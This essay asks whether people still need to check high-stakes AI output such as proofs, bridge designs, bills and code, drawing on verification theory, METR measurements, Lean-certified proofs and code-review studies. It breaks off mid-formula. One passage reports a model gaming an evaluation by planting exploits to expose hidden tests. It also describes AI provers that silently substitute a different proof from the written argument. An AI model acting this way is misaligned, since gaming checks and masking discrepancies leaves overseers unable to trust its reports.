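# Will human verification remain necessary for laws, engineering designs and other high-stakes outputs of advanced AI?

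## What it means to check an AI's work

Human verification of AI output means having a person examine what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. It became a distinct subject once AI systems, chiefly large language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text and then write text or code on request), began to produce mathematical proofs, software, engineering designs and draft laws faster than specialists could read them. How long people will need to keep checking depends on the kind of work and on what "checking" means, since the word covers several activities that do not always go together when a machine produces the work.

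Suppose a state transport department asks an AI system to design a footbridge over a river, with drawings, materials and load calculations, and to draft a bill that would let the state charge a toll for crossing it. Both documents arrive within the hour and look competent. Someone who could not have written either one in a month must now decide whether to build the bridge and whether to put the bill to a vote.

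### The terms

*Generation* means producing a candidate output, such as the drawings and calculations for the bridge. The *specification* is the statement of what the output must do or be. It might require the bridge to span 40 metres, carry a dense crowd and survive the worst flood in a century. *Verification* means checking whether the output meets the specification, as an engineer does by recalculating the stress in the main beams. *Validation* means checking whether the specification itself matches what people want. If it omits wheelchair access, a design with steps at each end can pass verification even though wheelchair users can't cross the bridge. *Authorisation* is the act by which a person or body entitled to decide adopts the output and takes responsibility for it, as when the head of the department signs the design so that construction can begin.

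A successful verification therefore shows only that the output agrees with something somebody wrote down. In computer science, for example, a mathematical proof that a program works on all inputs has to start from formal statements of what holds before and after the program runs, according to Grinnell College's lecture notes *Program Verification* (2007), and someone has to supply those statements. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that such proofs would ever play the same role in software as proofs do in mathematics, partly because real programs have complicated specifications and change is inevitable. A bridge's specification can also grow during the work, for instance when an engineer checking the beams notices the steps and adds requirements for them.

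### Three jobs for a human check

A person who checks an AI's work may be looking for errors, deciding whether the AI was asked for the right thing, or taking responsibility for the result. People can call a human check "necessary" for any of these jobs, but the word means something different for each.

Human error-finding is necessary as long as people catch mistakes that no other affordable method catches. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can change. If a structural analysis program or a second AI finds every fault that engineers find in the beams, and some that they miss, the engineers' recalculation becomes optional, even if the profession has long insisted on it.

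Deciding whether the department asked for the right thing is harder to hand over to an AI, because the right answer depends on what people want. An AI could help a great deal, perhaps by interviewing ten thousand residents and discovering the missing ramp before any engineer did. But its prediction of what residents want is good only insofar as it matches what they do want, so their wishes remain the standard even where they no longer do the checking. In the case of the bill, commuters, tourists and taxpayers want incompatible things from a toll, and there may be no correct answer for an AI to predict until somebody settles whose wishes prevail. Human verification is therefore close to necessary by definition in this job, though people are often content to let someone else guess about small matters.

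Someone has to take responsibility for an AI's work when a rule requires it. A bill becomes law because a legislature passes it, and even an AI with a flawless drafting record would not change that. People could change the rule, but they might have good reasons to keep it that have little to do with accuracy, since courts can fine people, licensing boards can revoke their licenses, and voters can remove them from office.

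Much of the disagreement about whether AI will outgrow human checking probably arises because people have different purposes for checking in mind. One person may argue that machines will soon find errors better than engineers do, and another that only a legislature can make law, and they may both be right about the same two documents. The case between these is difficult because the official who is responsible for a bridge can no longer tell whether it will stand.

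### When checking is easier than producing

How soon officials reach that position depends largely on the *asymmetry of verification*, the difference in effort between producing an output and checking it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against interlocking constraints. A child can check a filled grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits one to nine and that the printed clues are unchanged.

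Checking work can also take longer than producing it. Tracing every claim in a fact-filled essay to a source may take longer than writing the essay. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. His more extreme example is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli," which takes seconds to propose but would take researchers years to test for benefits in a general population. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers.

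These ratios can change if someone prepares an answer key or tests in advance. With a key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer can check someone else's code without reading it line by line. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Some of the work on the footbridge is easy to check and some is hard. Recalculating a beam from the drawings is fairly close to checking a sudoku, but finding out whether the riverbed is as firm as the design assumes requires drilling at the river.

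### P, NP and the halting problem

The belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one has a mathematical version. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within such a limit. One problem in NP is whether a partly filled sudoku grid of n² by n² cells has a solution. The certificate is a completed grid. It has n⁴ cells, each belonging to one row, one column and one box, so the check takes about 3n⁴ look-ups, or 243 for the ordinary puzzle. No known method of finding a solution stays within any such limit as n grows.

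Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains an open question. If it is true, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but, in the worst case, slow to find. The hopeful argument about AI starts from this difference and concludes that machines can do the slow search while people do the quick check.

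John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), objected to this argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the conclusion that checking is easier than producing *among problems for which checking is easy*, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim". His example of a problem outside that class is producing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing such a program is trivial, since one that prints a single word and stops will do, but no general method can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

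The impossibility has a short proof. Suppose a program H could correctly report, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. One could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H reports "halts" and halting if H reports "does not halt". When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H reports that it does not. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

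Wentworth's commenters mostly accepted the example but disputed its relevance. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but the transport department only needs a verdict on one bridge. For any single program, the halting question has a definite answer, which may be obvious from the code if the program contains no loops. A single program can still be hard to check. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic halts only if those axioms are inconsistent, and reading the code will not settle whether they are.

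The commenters suggested rejecting such a program and asking for another. A person who wants a program that halts can insist on one that plainly halts, or on a proof that it does, and can reject any proof that is too long to follow. One commenter points out that most websites already work this way. They don't let users post raw HTML, the code of web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece of it is harmless, so they accept a simpler format in which harm is easy to exclude. Another example in the discussion shows how a certificate, meaning evidence supplied along with an answer, can make checking much faster. Someone who sees only the product of two large primes has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Given the primes as well, they can confirm it with one multiplication and two fast primality tests. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*,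 by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formally treats a related contrast in software, between discovering true statements about a program and checking statements already supplied.

The department could follow the same policy and accept only conventional bridges with every calculation laid out. The designs it refuses may then include the best ones, a drawback the discussion mostly omits.

Wentworth replies that sending things back works only when the checker can see the difficulty. A producer under pressure to satisfy the checker may find outputs that look simple but aren't. He adds that everyday experience is misleading because people tend to delegate work they can easily check. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. His main opponent in the thread answers that delegation requires only a meaningful chance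 of catching a mistake. That seems right for many kinds of work, where a missed fault can be repaired and the next attempt improved, but it is much less reassuring for a bridge, where a missed fault could kill people.

The same opponent argues, more persuasively, that a fault is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Telling whether a program has a security hole may be very hard even when checking a demonstration of one is quite easy, so a second AI could search for holes and people could confirm what it finds. He had looked at results from a contest for C programs that look innocent but misbehave, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth replied that such collections would rarely include examples too subtle to recognise. The opponent suggested looking at cases that can be settled by testing, since a person who claims to have found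 a hole can attack the system and show it.

It is still easier to confirm that a design has a fault than to confirm that it has none. Someone who claims that a bridge has a weak joint can point to the joint, which serves as a short certificate for the claim. The claim that the bridge has no weak joint covers every joint under every load, and in general nobody knows of a short certificate for claims of that form. Another commenter observed that if people can trust a helper when it reports a problem but not when it reports none, they will fix one fault after another without ever learning that they have finished. The replies do show that the halting theorem puts no particular AI output beyond human checking, provided that the output comes in a checkable form and somebody, or something, finds the faults worth confirming.

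### How much there is to check

How demanding that condition is depends on how large a task AI systems can now complete alone. The most widely cited measurement comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, which METR finds by fitting an S-shaped curve to successes and failures. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than the AI's running time, which is usually several times shorter than the time a person would need.

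*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR's confidence interval for the later model runs from five to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness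 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the analysis and found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Checking is harder still because models now sometimes cheat, which provides real examples of Wentworth's worry about outputs that satisfy the checker without meeting the requirement. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and the resulting estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

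METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, so a long time horizon shows what AI can do when someone has already worked out how to check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update with longer and more open-ended tasks, describes capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, although the newest models' evaluations came closer to being useful than those from models of a year earlier.

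OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Researchers therefore still have to check whether an agent has succeeded at a given task.

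## Mathematical proofs: what people still check when a machine checks the logic

In mathematics, a machine can do most of the checking. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and many of the proofs came with a version that a computer can check step by step. Nobody needs to read those proofs to learn whether their logic holds. Mathematicians and physicists have still spent weeks examining some of them, mostly for faults that the computer's check does not cover.

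### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it, and a proof written in such a language is called a *formal proof*. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. They then state the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The proof takes the whole numbers r and s for which a = r + r and b = s + s, and shows that a + b is even by using r + s as k. To do this, it turns (r + r) + (s + s) into (r + s) + (r + s) by applying the rules of addition one at a time. A small program called the kernel checks that each step uses a rule it already has and that the rule gives exactly the next line. If the author uses r + 2s as k by mistake, no correct series of steps reaches the last line, and the kernel rejects the proof.

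Human and AI authors don't write out every step of a long proof. They give commands that amount to "finish this by algebra", and programs larger than the kernel search for the steps. Bugs in those programs matter little, because the kernel checks everything they find. To accept that the formal statement follows, a reader has to trust only the kernel, the few axioms from which the mathematics starts, and the computer.

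A formal proof is thus a certificate, like the filled sudoku grid, and it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model found it. The halting theorem is no obstacle, because the kernel only checks the proof it is given.

Authors can write "sorry" in place of a step's proof, and Lean will accept the step while they work on the rest. A reader of a finished proof should therefore check that it contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms, which a computer can do quickly. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, with a 249-page manuscript, Quartz (2026) reported no "sorry" in any of the ten formal proofs. Rerunning this kind of check takes no knowledge of the subject. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the IT company noze claims no authority to judge the results and discusses only how Lean guarantees them.

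### Comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem

The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean and mistakenly writing "prime" for "odd". Lean accepts a proof of the new statement because that statement is also true. The formal statement is a specification, and comparing it with the intended theorem is validation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this comparison as the crucial part of the checking people still have to do.

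The amount of human checking depends on the statement and the definitions behind it, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n > 2. This statement fits on one line of Lean, and anyone who knows what a power is can confirm that the line is right.

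Other theorems rest on definitions that take pages to state, and specialists may have several to choose from. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) wrote a Lean proof that the free quantum field, a theory whose particles never interact, exists in four dimensions and satisfies a list of requirements called the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, commented in *Formalization of QFT?* that the closely related Osterwalder–Schrader axioms would have made the task too easy, and that almost all the work went into fitting the theory to a particular measure-theoretic form. Lean would certify either theorem, so physicists still have to decide which one is worth having.

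In *autoformalisation*, an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, often writing the statements as well as the proofs. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks this way, producing about 500,000 lines of Lean with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who opened the files. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved exactly what Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained, and had failed on everything else.

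These verdicts come from individual users and cover particular books, and nobody seems to have counted the errors across all 26 books. They still show that thousands of declarations can pass the kernel while the statements are badly wrong. Meta had tried to prevent this by checking whether the translations were faithful, but it left most of that checking to other AIs.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

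A formal statement can also be right when nobody has checked the written proof beside it, as happened with the best-known AI proof so far. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official description lists four statements, A to D, two of which would mean that the flow always stays smooth and two that it can break down.

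OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims statements C and D. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force and forms a vortex, which shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model reached the result some 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The accompanying paper has 166 pages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians believe the proof to be wrong, and that their confidence rests largely on the Lean code, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said had compiled as expected. (Lean code "compiles" when Lean accepts it.)

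Bastounis and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether the Lean code also vouches for the 166 pages. They begin with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and it is true. The written proof, which they made faulty on purpose, goes like this: p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and this is at least 0 because both factors are at least 0 when x ≥ −1.

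Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. At x = 0 it equals −1, while p equals 1. The last step fails too, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The double root is really at 1, and the correct factorisation is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1, so the claim follows.

They gave the faulty argument to GPT-6 Astra as their "proof" and asked for a Lean version that compiles. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone told only that the Lean version compiled might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

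Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how such systems work. The AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the stated theorem. The AI therefore succeeds even if it repairs a mistake in the written argument or replaces the argument entirely. When the written argument is wrong, this process favors finding a different one.

They found the same thing on a larger scale in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square in which each edge joins up with the opposite one), where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the solution φ and its derivatives can be. If ‖G‖ᵣ stands for the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are as follows:

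| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Written paper | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The paper controls the solution with four extra derivatives of F, and the Lean code needs five.

Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k, and add up their contributions. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k can be no larger than about |k| to the power −r. Solving the equation multiplies this bound by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies it by another m factors of |k|, so each wave contributes at most about |k| to the power m + 1 − r. This exponent is −3 when r = m + 4 and −4 when r = m + 5. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite in both cases, so four derivatives beyond m are enough, and the Lean code requires one more than necessary.

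This doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, because the kernel checked everything that rests on the weaker bound, but the kernel never checked the bound in the paper. The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues work through is larger. A bound on the effect of pressure depends on one measure of the velocity in the paper but on two in Lean, because the Lean proof uses different inequalities to derive it.

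They describe such comparisons as delicate and very time-consuming. Yet when they directed GPT-6 Astra to Lemma 8.6 and asked it for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. Because they had told it where to look, this is little evidence of how well it would do with the whole paper. It does fit the argument that a fault is easy to confirm once a person or a machine has pointed it out.

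Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. That seems the most likely explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether the flow can break down can rely on the Lean code, as long as the formal statement is the right one. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 has to check it like any other lemma in an unrefereed paper.

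### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarise informally by calling faithful autoformalisation harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The theorem concerns texts with a hidden assumption. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, in the variables n and x₁, …, xₖ. It picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. A faithful translator must translate the passage if nₑ exists and decline otherwise.

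For k = 2 and the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, no such number exists, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. An AI can still produce Lean code that compiles. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code takes nₑ to be 0 and r to be 1. It then gives a valid proof of the identity for that r, even though the textbook doesn't define r in this case.

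The theorem states that for k ≥ 9 no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial in the list, whether nₑ exists, even with the help of an imaginary device that answers every halting question. The obvious method is to check n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. The device can determine whether the equation has a solution for any single n, because a program that tries every combination of x₁ to xₖ halts exactly if there is one. The translator will eventually reach an n with no solution if one exists, but otherwise it will keep checking forever without reaching an answer. The theorem shows that no other method works for every polynomial in the list either. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to get even harder problems, with no upper limit within the standard scale of such difficulty.

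This worst-case result means that any translator that always gives an answer will get some text wrong, but it doesn't show how common such texts are in mathematics. Authors seldom define a number by a search that could run forever without first showing that the search succeeds, and a referee would object if they did. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a human translator, unless people can decide questions that no algorithm can.

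The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator who may answer "the text does not show that this number exists". An AI could follow the same policy of sending unclear work back. It could also write the assumption into the Lean statement, so that it begins "if such a number exists" and everyone can see what is missing. Bastounis and colleagues would probably reply that current systems do neither, because they keep trying until Lean accepts something. I think that complaint is fair, but it is about how companies build these systems and what they reward, and a different design could fix it. For ordinary mathematics, the Meta textbooks and the Navier–Stokes lemmas are better evidence of a problem than the theorem is, though critics picked them out and they don't yield an error rate.

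### The Yang–Mills proof

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem left little doubt about what a solution had to show. Yang–Mills theory is a harder case. Physicists use its equations to describe three of the four known forces, and the equations' predictions match experiments very closely. The prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, by constructing it rigorously and without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles.

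On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence part. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, who withheld it while they assessed it. Mint reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and the Lean version is about a million lines of code.

The committee relied on Lean's kernel to check the logic. In their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, dated 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal treatment. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and released the Lean code. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages.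 They could be satisfied without that understanding because judging whether a theorem is about Yang–Mills theory takes a thorough knowledge of the theory but much less knowledge of the proof.

In a fourth statement under the same title, on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that their check had found two faults. The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean's kernel could not have caught either fault, because it checks only whether a proof of the stated theorem is valid.

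Woit objected that even so, the theorem doesn't prove "existence" in the sense the prize problem requires. One way to construct a difficult theory is to write down a series of approximations, show that they stay within certain bounds, and conclude that some of them must converge to a limit. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a selection that converges, but the argument doesn't show to which number. Similarly, approximations to Yang–Mills theory might converge to something else, such as a free theory without interactions. The official problem description, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, therefore requires such an argument to also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. According to Woit, OpenAI produced this kind of argument without establishing the mass gap or anything comparable.

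The statement of 25 November does not directly address Woit's objection. The committee's stronger tests are relevant to the worry that the limit might be some other theory, and its judgement carries some weight because one member, Jaffe, helped write the conditions that Woit cites. Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", but a proof can be that, and be about Yang–Mills theory, without meeting the terms of the prize. After the November release, Woit repeated that the claim to have solved half the prize problem was untrue, and remarked that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims.

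Running Lean again cannot settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. Specialists will have to compare that theorem, and the committee's additional tests, with the official description. They can now do so because on 25 November the committee also released all its remaining material, including the 1,147 pages, after what it called "a good deal of controversy" about the delay. It marked every newly released item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

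### The 722 manuscripts

The committee gave its verdict on one result about two weeks after OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement. Three weeks before that announcement, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts at once. Business Standard reports that they cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the results.

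Both outlets report that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions and that OpenAI will add more. Neither says how many there are or how many errors readers have found, so it is hard to estimate how reliable the collection is. If a manuscript has a Lean version, a specialist can concentrate on the statement and its definitions; otherwise, somebody must read the proof. At one a week, reading all 722 would take one mathematician nearly 14 years.

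Producing results is cheap by comparison. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding its ten solutions, published in August, at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument. Repeating that human work for hundreds of papers would cost far more. OpenAI says it plans to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

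### Correct proofs that teach little

Even a correct Lean proof of the right theorem can disappoint mathematicians, because many want a proof to explain why the theorem is true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, initiated a statement that called solving problems a tool and a proxy for understanding. It warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

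The complaint applies especially to Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine explains that a breakdown in the idealised equations has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules. Mathematicians wanted the answer largely for the methods that would come with it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on closely related problems with an Anthropic researcher, hoped for new tools for understanding complicated flows, which might in time improve models of turbulence.

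Mathematicians have still learned something from the OpenAI proof. It relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow into one that breaks down. The two had not managed to keep the force smooth, as the prize problem requires, but mathematicians now have good reason to believe that the method can be made to work with a smooth force. Gómez-Serrano thinks the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

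Henry Yuen also had a mixed reaction to one of the ten August results. He had proved a weaker version in 2016 and had always meant to return to the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the new proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, and is pleased that it starts where his paper left off. But he finds OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque and expects to need some time to digest the proof.

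AI may help with this too. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. These explanations are also translations, from Lean into prose, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that they can be unfaithful in the same ways. A reader who wants to learn from one still has to work through the argument and check that each step makes sense.

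## Software: review, tests and formal verification

Very little software comes with a formal proof. Programmers check most code by having a colleague read it and by running tests. AI systems now write so much code that companies are changing how they review and test it.

Code review, testing and formal proof each miss different mistakes. Suppose an AI writes a function to decide whether a year is a leap year, and it returns "yes" for every year divisible by four. A colleague who reads the code may approve it, since many people remember the rule that way. The function is right for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but wrong for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Tests, which check the function's results for chosen years, will miss the mistake unless they include a year like 2100. A formal proof covers every year, but it shows only that the function matches its specification.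 If the person who writes the specification also believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the proof will succeed even though the function is wrong for 2100.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of edits that others can inspect before someone merges it into the main copy of the program. If a change turns out badly, someone can *revert* it to restore the old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average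 active developer produced 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

AI probably did not cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain, and some other methods gave lower estimates. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

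The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

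The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would also keep it high. The revert rate is better evidence, and it makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because when a change breaks the product within days, someone often reverts it.

A steady share of reverts doesn't show that the new system of review catches as much as the old one did. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. A security hole that no attacker has found produces no revert, and neither does code that works today but nobody will be able to modify next year. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays the same. If one pull request in a hundred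 is a revert and the company triples its pull requests, it has three times as many bad changes to undo. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than either. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been fixing new ones introduced by AI. He and colleagues had no access to the company's records of reported faults and could not tell which. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

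Nearly all the human reviews that disappeared were ones with comments, which makes the steady revert rate more surprising. The AI reviewers may have caught what those people would have caught, or the comments may seldom have concerned faults serious enough to require a revert. Reviewers also comment to explain how the program works and to keep the code readable, and the effects of losing those comments would take much longer to show. The company could test the first explanation by planting known faults and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds.

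Other organisations show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted work got through faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members.

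### From writing code to releasing it

Merging a change is not the last step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates for people who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, shrink at each step towards a finished product:

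| Measure | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which they measure in commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is only for illustration, the output Y of a stage is

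Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

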